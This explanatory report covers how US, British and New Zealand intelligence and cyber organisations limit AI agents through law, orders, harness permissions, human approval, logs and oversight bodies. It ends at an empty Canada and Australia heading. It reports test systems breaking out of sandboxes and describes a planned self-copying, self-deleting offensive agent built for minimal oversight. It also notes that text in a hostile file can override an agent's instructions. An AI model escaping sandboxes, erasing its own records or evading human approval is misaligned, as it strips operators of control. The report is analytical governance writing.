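# How defence intelligence agencies and cyber commands constrain AI: built-in rules, human override, traceability and legal scope

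## What cyber commands and intelligence agencies use AI for, and where limits can be placed

A cyber command is a military organisation that runs and defends its country's military computer networks and, when ordered, attacks an adversary's. An intelligence agency collects information, much of it secretly, and assesses what it means for the people who have to act on it. Both now use artificial intelligence (AI), much of it commercial, and must keep it within the laws, policies and orders that bind their own staff. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. Its two central organisations, U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), are easy to compare because General Joshua Rudd leads both.

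*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), presented to the Senate, describes three U.S. Cyber Command missions. The Cyber National Mission Force defends the country against foreign hackers. The Department of War Cyber Defense Command operates and secures the military's own networks. (Department of War has been the secondary name of the Department of Defense since September 2025.) Headquarters under the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps support commanders around the world with "full spectrum" operations, which include attack. U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) lists disrupting, degrading and destroying an adversary's capabilities among the command's tasks.

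NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency's work as cybersecurity and signals intelligence, which is the interception of foreign communications and other electronic signals. Most of what the NSA produces is information or protection, such as reports, warnings and the codes that secure weapons systems. Intelligence and operations overlap, since the agency also enables network operations and sends staff to war zones, and Rudd told senators that leading both the NSA and Cyber Command lets him decide "at the speed of war". The distinction still matters for AI because an analyst misled by a bad summary may notice the error, while a bad command to a firewall takes effect immediately.

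### What the systems do now

The AI systems that intelligence agencies discuss in public mostly help analysts read and write. They are built on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text and produce text in response to requests. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (2026) describes two of them. Osiris, built by the CIA, summarises openly available material for staff across the 18 US intelligence agencies. ChatDIA is the Defense Intelligence Agency's language model on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a top-secret network. The CIA also plans AI "coworkers" that draft and edit, though its deputy director, Michael Ellis, says they will not "do the thinking" for analysts. The NSA is interested in using AI for triage, the first sorting of what it collects. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data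 troves* (2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster.

Cyber Command has more use for agents, which are models that take actions through software tools, such as querying logs or isolating a computer. The command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The money would fund reconnaissance, attack planning, defence (such as faster analysis of malicious software), shared foundations such as model training and assurance, and access to language models at several levels of classification. This work doesn't seem to be managed centrally. A command official told Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*,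 that everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing, so the rules probably vary between projects too.

The best-documented project belongs to Army Cyber Command, the Army's contribution to the force. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians whose only job is to build agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed it that August. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) gives the first list of agent roles: developers, data engineers, host analysts (who check individual computers for signs of intrusion) and exploitation analysts (who study how to get into a system and what to take from it). Other agents play the attacker in exercises. The task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that copied human workflows, and by August the command was running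 17 mission elements that search the Defense Department's network every day.

By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that helps local defenders secure a network, with an agent in every role. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents train, then work in a sandbox (a closed test environment), and only then move onto the Army's part of the live network. Eubank said at the same conference that a human remains in the loop for all of their work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). This pace looks fast compared with the command's July 2025 roadmap, which led from assisted operations to "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033" (Roman, *Forging the Future*, 2025).

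Eubank's command has chosen not to use commercial frontier models, the most capable on the market, partly because of their running costs. The rest of the department has adopted them.

### Bringing commercial models onto classified networks

Most customers use a commercial model over the internet, on computers that the vendor or a cloud company runs. This isn't possible on secret networks, many of which have an air gap, a separation from the internet and other outside networks. These networks contain enclaves, closed parts with their own security level, access rules and administrators. To use a frontier model there, somebody has to install a copy inside and keep it up to date.

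Rudd created a task force to work out how models from OpenAI, Google and others can run safely on the "high side", the networks with the highest classification. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports this, citing three people who spoke to Politico. The group spans both of Rudd's organisations, with a Cyber Command officer leading it and most of the technical expertise coming from the NSA's AI Security Center. (The centre now calls itself the NSA SI Security Center, because the Trump administration has since adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its official term for AI.)

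Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, finds software flaws faster than the best human hackers. When US intelligence agencies tried it on highly sensitive government systems, it identified vulnerabilities within hours, an official told the Associated Press (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had said that the tool "broke into" almost all classified systems. The official's claim is narrower, because finding a flaw within hours does not mean exploiting it. By August the NSA was using Mythos "experimentally" to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, even though the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products after a quarrel over terms of use (*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, New York Times,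 reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Anthropic was therefore not among the eight companies whose agreements the War Department announced in May 2026: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", a phrase that does not settle how far a vendor may add its own limits. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are security grades for cloud systems. Level 6 handles data up to secret, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that some of the companies had yet to settle the details of their contracts, and that the department gave neither a price nor a date for the models' arrival. The department's figure of 1.3 million users is for GenAI.mil,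 an unclassified platform, not the classified networks.

### How much outsiders can know

Most of the operational rules are classified, including the orders a team works under, the tools an agent may use on a given network and the point at which a person must approve. The logs are mostly classified too. The public gets testimony, budget requests, contract notices, conference talks and the occasional leak, all of which are slanted in some way. Officials describe safeguards in general terms without publishing the text. Eubank said in October that none of his agents had strayed, but no outsider can check. Budget requests and contract notices show what somebody wants to buy, but they are weak evidence of whether it works. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" for compliance with the law, but he did not identify the models the agency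 relies on, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, lists a handful of known NSA uses of AI and adds that this is about all the public knows. Public sources therefore provide decent evidence of what kinds of limit exist, but little evidence of whether any of them held in a particular operation.

### The path of a request

Commercial AI agents share a general design, and a military agent very likely handles a request in much the same stages. For example, an analyst on a Cyber Protection Team might suspect that a computer on an Army network is sending files to a hostile server. The analyst types a request asking the agent to check the computer and disconnect it if the suspicion is correct.

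Several limits apply before a team starts work on a network. The law determines whether the team may look at that network at all, and an order sets out the mission and what the team may do there. If a vendor supplied the AI model, the contract may exclude some uses. The model's training also affects how it tends to respond, including what it refuses.

The analyst's request goes first to the harness, the software that gives the model tools, permissions and instructions and passes the model's actions on to other systems. The harness checks who the analyst is and adds standing instructions, such as "examine only the machines on this list", and a description of the available tools. A classifier, a separate program that flags or blocks forbidden kinds of input or output, may screen the request and these additions before the model receives them.

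The model then returns only text. When an agent "acts", the model has produced something like a filled-in form that names a tool and its settings, such as a request to read the last day's connection records for a machine. The harness determines whether anything happens next. A classifier can screen the form. Tool permissions apply after that, and the account the tool runs under may be able to read records but not change anything. Reading the records probably needs nobody's approval, but disconnecting the machine from the network may well need it, and the harness can wait until a person approves. The tool then runs, the machine is disconnected, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This cycle can repeat dozens of times before the analyst gets a final answer, and a log can record every pass. Because the link between model and tool is a weak point, the NSA issued security guidance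 in May 2026 on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links. The release appears in NSA's *News & Highlights*.

| Limit | Who can change it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress; courts, by interpretation | The agency reads a statute one way and a court another |
| Order | President, secretary or commander | It comes too late, or hits people it was not aimed at |
| Contract | Government and vendor together | The two sides disagree about what a phrase covers |
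| Training | Whoever trains the model | The model goes along with a forbidden request, or refuses a lawful one |
| Instructions | Whoever runs the harness | The model's output ignores them, or text in a hostile file overrides them |
| Classifier | Vendor or government, depending on who runs it | It misses a forbidden request or blocks a harmless one |
| Tool permission | Network administrators | The account can do more than the task needs |
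| Human approval | The commander who sets the procedure | A hurried person approves without reading |
| Log | The system's owner | It has gaps, or nobody reads it |

Some of these limits are much firmer than others. Training and instructions make some outputs unlikely, while tool permissions apply whatever the model outputs. If the model's account cannot change the firewall, no wording of the request will change it. Even permissions depend on sound software around the model. Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, has pointed to incidents at three major AI companies in which systems under test broke out of their sandboxes. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026) reports his concern that, without defined limits, one system's actions could affect the networks of all the roughly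 600 organisations connected to JWICS.

A government order can cut off more users than it targets. In June 2026 the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, and Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed the limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). About two weeks later, the government lifted the ban on foreigners.

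Army Cyber Command is also seeking an offensive agent codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, according to documents obtained by The Intercept. It is meant to enter an adversary's network, find targets, copy itself onto nearby devices and then delete itself, reporting back as little as possible. The project page says it "must operate with minimal human oversight". No working version is publicly known, and the command did not answer questions about how it would prevent unintended damage, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). An agent that stays silent cannot ask for approval, and one that deletes itself may also delete its log. Almost every limit on such a weapon would therefore have to be in place before launch, including the triggers operators use to set what it attacks and where.

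## United States guidance on AI in national security systems

A national security system is a US government information system that handles intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. Its rules are separate from those for civilian systems. Acts of Congress rank highest. Below them, a president's memorandum binds the executive agencies it addresses, a cabinet secretary's memorandum binds one department, and lower officials write the instructions that staff use day to day. Most of the rules on AI are not statutes, so a president can revoke a predecessor's rules without Congress, as Donald Trump did in June 2026.

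Enforcement also happens mostly inside the government. The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026 both end with a standard clause that gives outsiders no right to sue over them. Someone wrongly flagged as a terrorist by an AI system could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but couldn't win merely by showing that an agency had skipped a step required by a memorandum.

### The 2024 framework

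The Biden administration set out its rules in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25. It covered the intelligence agencies and almost every other agency that used AI as part of a national security system. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the details.

The framework banned nine uses of AI, but several of the bans were limited. One forbade agencies to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal. Another let them use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Other bans were stricter. AI could not make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies could not circulate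 intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers. A human also had to stay in the loop for the critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A larger group of uses counted as "high impact", meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect national security, rights or safety. Examples included tracking people in real time by their biometrics and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. The group also included malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight and risks spreading by itself or damaging critical infrastructure. ECHOTRIBBLE, the self-copying agent that Army Cyber Command is seeking, might well have qualified as high impact.

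Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and likely failures. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange human oversight. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Each year, it had to send the president's national security adviser an inventory of its high-impact uses of AI.

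An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices, but not the nine bans, for one application at a time. Each waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer could not delegate this power, and had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department and the intelligence community also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

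It is unclear how much of this guidance agencies ever put into practice. They had 180 days to start following the practices, so the deadline fell in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon changed direction before Trump repealed NSM-25. On 9 January 2026 it issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes for contractors. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It binds the whole department, including Cyber Command and the NSA, but not the CIA or the Department of Homeland Security.

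Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. He ordered seven flagship projects, one of which develops agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). He also wants the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Thirty days leaves little time to test a model properly for a classified network.

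The most important change for anyone relying on internal safeguards is a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and authorisations to operate (the formal security approvals a system needs before running on a network). Taken literally, this power could let the board set aside any testing rule that rests on department policy alone. The strategy sets no time limit on the waivers and doesn't require a public count of them.

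Hegseth also redefined "Responsible AI". The department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" and use models free of vendor policies that limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The enforcement measures all favour speed. Project leaders report progress every month, funding depends on usage and mission impact figures, and an office that refuses a data request from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. There is no comparable penalty for fielding an unsafe system. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

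### NSPM-11

Trump issued his own rules on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which immediately repealed NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise", which comprises the Department of War, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role.

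The memorandum has four pillars. Under *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. *Adaptation* means starting from commercial or open-source AI, and customising it or building in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. *Assurance* covers testing and security. It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *Accountability* makes commanders and agency heads answerable for civil liberties at every level of command.

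Assurance rests on four properties. The agent that checks a suspicious computer on an Army network is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, such as an ordinary day with complete logs. It is robust if it still performs acceptably when circumstances change, for instance when an intruder has deleted half of the logs. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, so a steerable agent actually aims to examine only the machines on its list. Controllability is the ability to monitor the agent's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, such as reconnecting a computer it has wrongly cut off.

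None of these definitions requires a person to approve an action beforehand, so an agent could act alone and still count as controllable if somebody can watch it and correct what goes wrong. ECHOTRIBBLE seems less likely to qualify, because it is meant to report back as little as possible. The definition of steerability does not specify whose objectives count, though the accountability pillar suggests that they are the commander's.

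NSPM-11 bans agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little because existing law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The limits on what an agency may collect still depend on how its lawyers and the courts read the existing statutes.

In its strongest enforcement measure, the memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The memorandum sets no deadline for this, although Small Wars Journal (2026) lists it among the 90-day tasks. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing threat intelligence, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The NSA's experimental use of Anthropic's Mythos would fit that description,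 but whether the agency has such an exception is not publicly known. The clause clearly grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that courts have given mixed rulings on that dispute.

| Matter | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chain of command | Responsible for military AI | Responsible at every level | Kept |
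| Yearly review of agency guidance | Required | Required | Kept |
| Testing before use | Required for high-impact uses, with steps listed | Required in general; methods to follow | Kept in outline |
| Banned uses | Nine | Three | Mostly dropped |
| High-impact uses | Defined, with examples | No such category | Dropped, but could return in later policy |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | Every year | None | Dropped |
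| International humanitarian and human rights law | Named | "Applicable laws" only | Dropped by name |
| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safety practice | Let an agency keep a vendor | Purpose changed |
| Vendor's power to disable a system | No rule | Forbidden | Added |
| Ending contracts over vendor conduct | No rule | Required | Added |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* defends the repeal by blaming NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. The first charge has some basis, since the 2024 framework did tell chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion. The second is weak, because NSM-25 told officials to make buying easier so that the government could choose from a wide range of AI systems. Anthropic also says that it became the first company to put frontier models on classified networks in June 2024, four months before Biden issued the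 memorandum.

### The argument over civil liberties

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued against the new memorandum within days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect civil liberties but gives them little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens". Surveillance law protects "US persons", which includes permanent residents as well as citizens. A memorandum can't take those rights away, and NSPM-11 itself requires agencies to follow the law. But an engineer who copies the phrase when building a filter for protected people could leave out permanent residents.

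*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations essays by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, is more favourable. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees more continuity than change, because experts from both parties have long wanted humans to stay responsible for military AI and NSPM-11 makes commanders accountable. His main worry is that an accountability framework only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does.

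Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the government can't build frontier models and so must use its power as a customer. In his view, NSPM-11 makes assurance a term of the contract, so companies must supply systems that the government can test, monitor and cut off, or risk losing the contract. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. Nguyen adds that Trump has brought testing in-house, whereas Biden sent it through a civilian standards institute. This overstates the difference, because NSM-25 gave the institute voluntary tests of models before public release and left agencies themselves to evaluate the AI they planned to use.

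Horowitz is right about the principles, but EPIC has the stronger argument about the text. A contract can require a vendor to deliver a controllable system, but it doesn't establish whether an analyst may use that system to label someone a terrorist, or what the agency must check first. The 2024 framework set those rules, while NSPM-11 leaves them to a policy that other officials had to write.

### What the agencies have delivered

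That policy was due on 3 September 2026, 90 days after Trump signed. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems, was to issue it with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. No public version was known by early December. A classified version may exist, but agencies have had no public replacement for the 2024 framework since June.

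Trump told the drafters to stay as close as appropriate to M-25-21, OMB's 2025 memorandum on civilian agencies' use of AI, which also has a high-impact category. If they did, much of Biden's structure would probably return under another name.

Three other tasks had the same deadline: an update of Directive 3000.09 (the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons), a classified annex, and a roadmap for high-security computing that includes a test range for AI. The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, but the request doesn't show that the roadmap is finished.

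A longer list of tasks was due on 3 October, after 120 days. Agencies were to speed up their buying of models from several vendors, help willing companies protect their technology, begin exchanging data and models across enclaves, train staff, and start building a reserve of outside experts. They were also to give the White House a joint strategy on AI risk and a set of standard testing methods. The absence of a public document is little evidence that they missed the deadline, since the testing methods need only be published "where appropriate" and the White House reviews the strategy first.

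The visible results are mostly reorganisations. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the NSA planned a new AI mission centre that would start in October and be fully running by January 2027. The CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. These changes serve the adoption pillar, and there is much less public evidence of progress on assurance.

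Trump ordered on 29 September that "super intelligence" become the official term for AI, but this shouldn't change which systems the rules cover. The Navy's version of the order keeps the existing legal definition, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, and NSPM-11 uses the same one.

### NSPM-12 and the power to order a system off

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, issued after NSPM-11, Trump re-established the committee that was due to produce the AI policy, with a member of the National Security Council staff as chair. Its members represent the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA. Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with the committee's directives, so an AI policy issued as a directive would bind them.

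President Trump's NSPM-12 is about cybersecurity in general, but one of its powers matters for AI. When a serious threat to information security arises, the director of the NSA, General Rudd, can order an agency to take "any lawful action" with a national security system, including one that a contractor runs. He could presumably use this power to have a compromised AI agent switched off. It would not help with an agent that is secure but gives bad advice or looks at data it shouldn't. NSPM-12 does not authorize anyone to interfere with the methods of intelligence collection or covert action.

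### Rules inside the agencies

The intelligence community also has its own AI guidance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published AI ethics principles in 2020, with a framework of questions for people building or using a system, and Intelligence Community Directive 505, on AI, followed in January 2025. The ethics documents are older than NSM-25, so its repeal doesn't obviously affect them. The directive's status is less certain because it might count as "associated guidance". In either case, NSPM-11 requires agency heads to revise their policies once the government-wide ones are published.

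In the meantime, the Department of Homeland Security has revised its Directive 139-08 on AI, which covers its intelligence elements and national security systems. The revised directive took effect in September 2026 and keeps several bans. For example, staff may not rely solely on AI output for an arrest, a search or the denial of a benefit. But the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses", as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports. The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons for a waiver.

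In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the waivers have no expiry date and need no independent review or notice to Congress. Under the 2024 framework, waivers lapsed after a year unless renewed and could not be applied to the bans. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is part of Homeland Security, says that its use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements. In September, it awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people.

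The directive sets one outer limit on waivers, which must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. For civilian systems, that policy includes M-25-21. For national security systems, the main policy is the document that was due in September. Until that document is published, only statutes, regulations and NSPM-11's three short bans limit what the officer can waive.

Some lower-level rules are stricter than anything in the presidential memoranda. Since 8 September, a Pentagon instruction has required developers to treat AI-written code as unverified input. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Vendors must guarantee that they won't train public models on government data or prompts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*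 gives the details. An auditor can check compliance with these rules, but they apply to writing software and barely cover what an agent may do once it is running.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

A statute would be harder to set aside, because neither the Barrier Removal Board nor Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive one, and a new president can't repeal it alone. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into the defence and intelligence bills, including the surveillance ban, the assurance rules and money for independent evaluation. Horowitz also thinks Congress should closely oversee military AI in this year's defence bill.

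The annual National Defense Authorization Act is the obvious place for Congress to set rules on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Because Kelly's provision concerns lethal force, it would probably not cover most cyber operations or an agency's use of AI to sort intercepted messages. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust guardrails in the final act.

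Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, record that by the middle of that month the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators then had to merge the two, and they can drop a provision that appears in only one. The bill was still pending on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance.

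## Guidance in allied and other countries

Britain still has a detailed public framework for military AI, which the United States has lacked since June 2026. The same questions apply to every country's rules, including Britain's: whether they cover intelligence and cyber work, who is responsible for the AI, what control people must keep over it, what records they must make, and who checks compliance.

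### The UK Ministry of Defence

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936). The November 2024 version appears to be the latest published, although the ministry promised to review it at least every two years.

JSP 936 applies to all the ministry's staff and to every stage of a system's life. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, learning algorithms for command and control, and tools that suggest courses of action. Cyber operations aren't among the examples, but the directive's definition of software is broad enough to include an agent that hunts for intruders on a military network. Common office tools are excluded if the risk from their output is low.

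The directive doesn't bind MI5, MI6 or the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, because they aren't part of the ministry. The National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, is a partnership between defence and the intelligence agencies. It is unclear from the public text how far JSP 936 applies to the force.

Unlike the American framework of 2024, JSP 936 contains no list of banned uses. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, and that almost any concept could become acceptable with the right controls. The approval process is therefore very important. Staff rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of ethical harm. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation concerned, major ones go to a defence-wide committee, and the worst go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (a very senior civil servant) or, exceptionally,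 to ministers.

The rating uses residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so it will be too low if they don't. For example, an agent that can disconnect military computers might be rated severe if it acted alone but moderate if an operator must approve each disconnection. If operators later approve requests without reading them, the safeguard no longer works, but the agent will already have avoided senior scrutiny because of it. The directive requires staff to reassess risks throughout a system's life, which might reveal the problem.

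Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that seventeen organisations, including Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, have appointed an officer. These officers set up governance but do not test or certify systems themselves.

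The ministry wants to achieve "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase it also uses for weapons, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports. For each agreed context, staff must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. They don't need a person to approve every action, so an agent that acts alone while somebody watches could comply. But if a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right people have reviewed it. This duty is firmer than "controllability" in NSPM-11, which requires only the ability to take corrective action.

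The record-keeping rules cover a system's development in more detail than its actions on a particular day. Staff must identify systems that contain AI, label documents and images made with its help, and record where data came from. They must also monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which they decide themselves. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook with templates for model cards (short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits) and system cards (similar records for the whole system around the model). Whittaker notes in *AI and Defence*, a guide for suppliers, that the handbook's legal and ethical content was still in development.

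### How far the British directive has taken hold

*Laying the Groundwork*, the Ministry of Defence's own report, describes the system as at a "formative stage". Every organisation reported a shortage of qualified people. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a few were not yet using AI. The ministry gives no figures on how many systems it has approved, refused or withdrawn, so the report is better evidence that the posts exist than that they have stopped any system from being used.

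A freedom of information request revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may not breach the labelling rule, given the exception for low-risk office tools, but it means that nobody at the centre can easily tell whether staff follow the rule.

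The directive also allows some flexibility. Its cover note describes much of the text as an "ideal end state", and when a requirement can't be met, staff may tailor it after assessing the extra risk. Procurement is another gap. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made procurement faster without necessarily addressing what is specific to AI.

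Foreign models are probably the hardest case. Before the ministry uses AI developed abroad, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. But Britain depends heavily on American frontier models, and its evaluators get access to them through "trust and goodwill", according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). An officer may therefore have to vouch for a model that the ministry has only partly examined.

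### Who watches the British and New Zealand agencies

British intelligence agencies work under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. For the most intrusive powers, such as interception, a minister issues a warrant and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) then inspects how the agencies use those powers. This system was not designed for AI, which can change how much intrusion a given warrant permits in practice. If an agency lawfully collects a million messages and its analysts can read only a thousand, most of the senders keep some privacy, but a language model can read every message and remove that protection.

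IPCO (2025) has made this its main interest in AI. Its inspectors ask whether the technology increases the number of people whom authorities can investigate, and whether it changes the intrusion on those people or on bystanders. Its expert advisers have gone further into the mechanics. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) is a list of questions for people who commission, build or use a model. Several would suit an intelligence agent well:

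- Who may change the model's settings, and when?
- Can operators halt the work partway, to avoid producing results that nobody needs?
- Do results go straight into another model without a person looking at them?
- Is human inspection achievable, or does the system produce too much too quickly?

The last question is the most useful, because requiring people to check every output is worthless if they can't keep up. But the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and IPCO stresses that the panel's advice cannot constrain a judicial commissioner's decision.

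Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the three intelligence agencies, as well as Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force. It can examine operations as well as policy and spending. Its work on the systems that AI runs on is largely secret. Keir Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, told Parliament that he had received the committee's closed report on cloud technologies and that the government had sent a closed reply. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) criticises the "long-standing inadequacy" of the committee's governance, resources and remit.

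*NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is the best public account of an inspection. Horsley, the inspector-general of New Zealand's security service and signals intelligence agency, found that neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. They used it to sort large or messy collections of data for people to analyse, and Horsley's impression was that staff understood the need to verify the results.

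Horsley explains that New Zealand's intelligence statute does not mention AI, so the legality of using AI depends on what an agency does with it. An agency needs no authorisation to test a tool on dummy data. It does need a warrant for covert surveillance in a private place, and the warrant authorises the intrusion rather than the AI. The review's main criticism was that guidance on AI was scattered across the agencies' document systems. Horsley wants one current, easily found source of information for each tool. The public summary omits technical capabilities and operations, so outsiders can't test its conclusions, but an inspector with access to secret material is a much more reliable source than an agency's press office.

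### Canada and Australia

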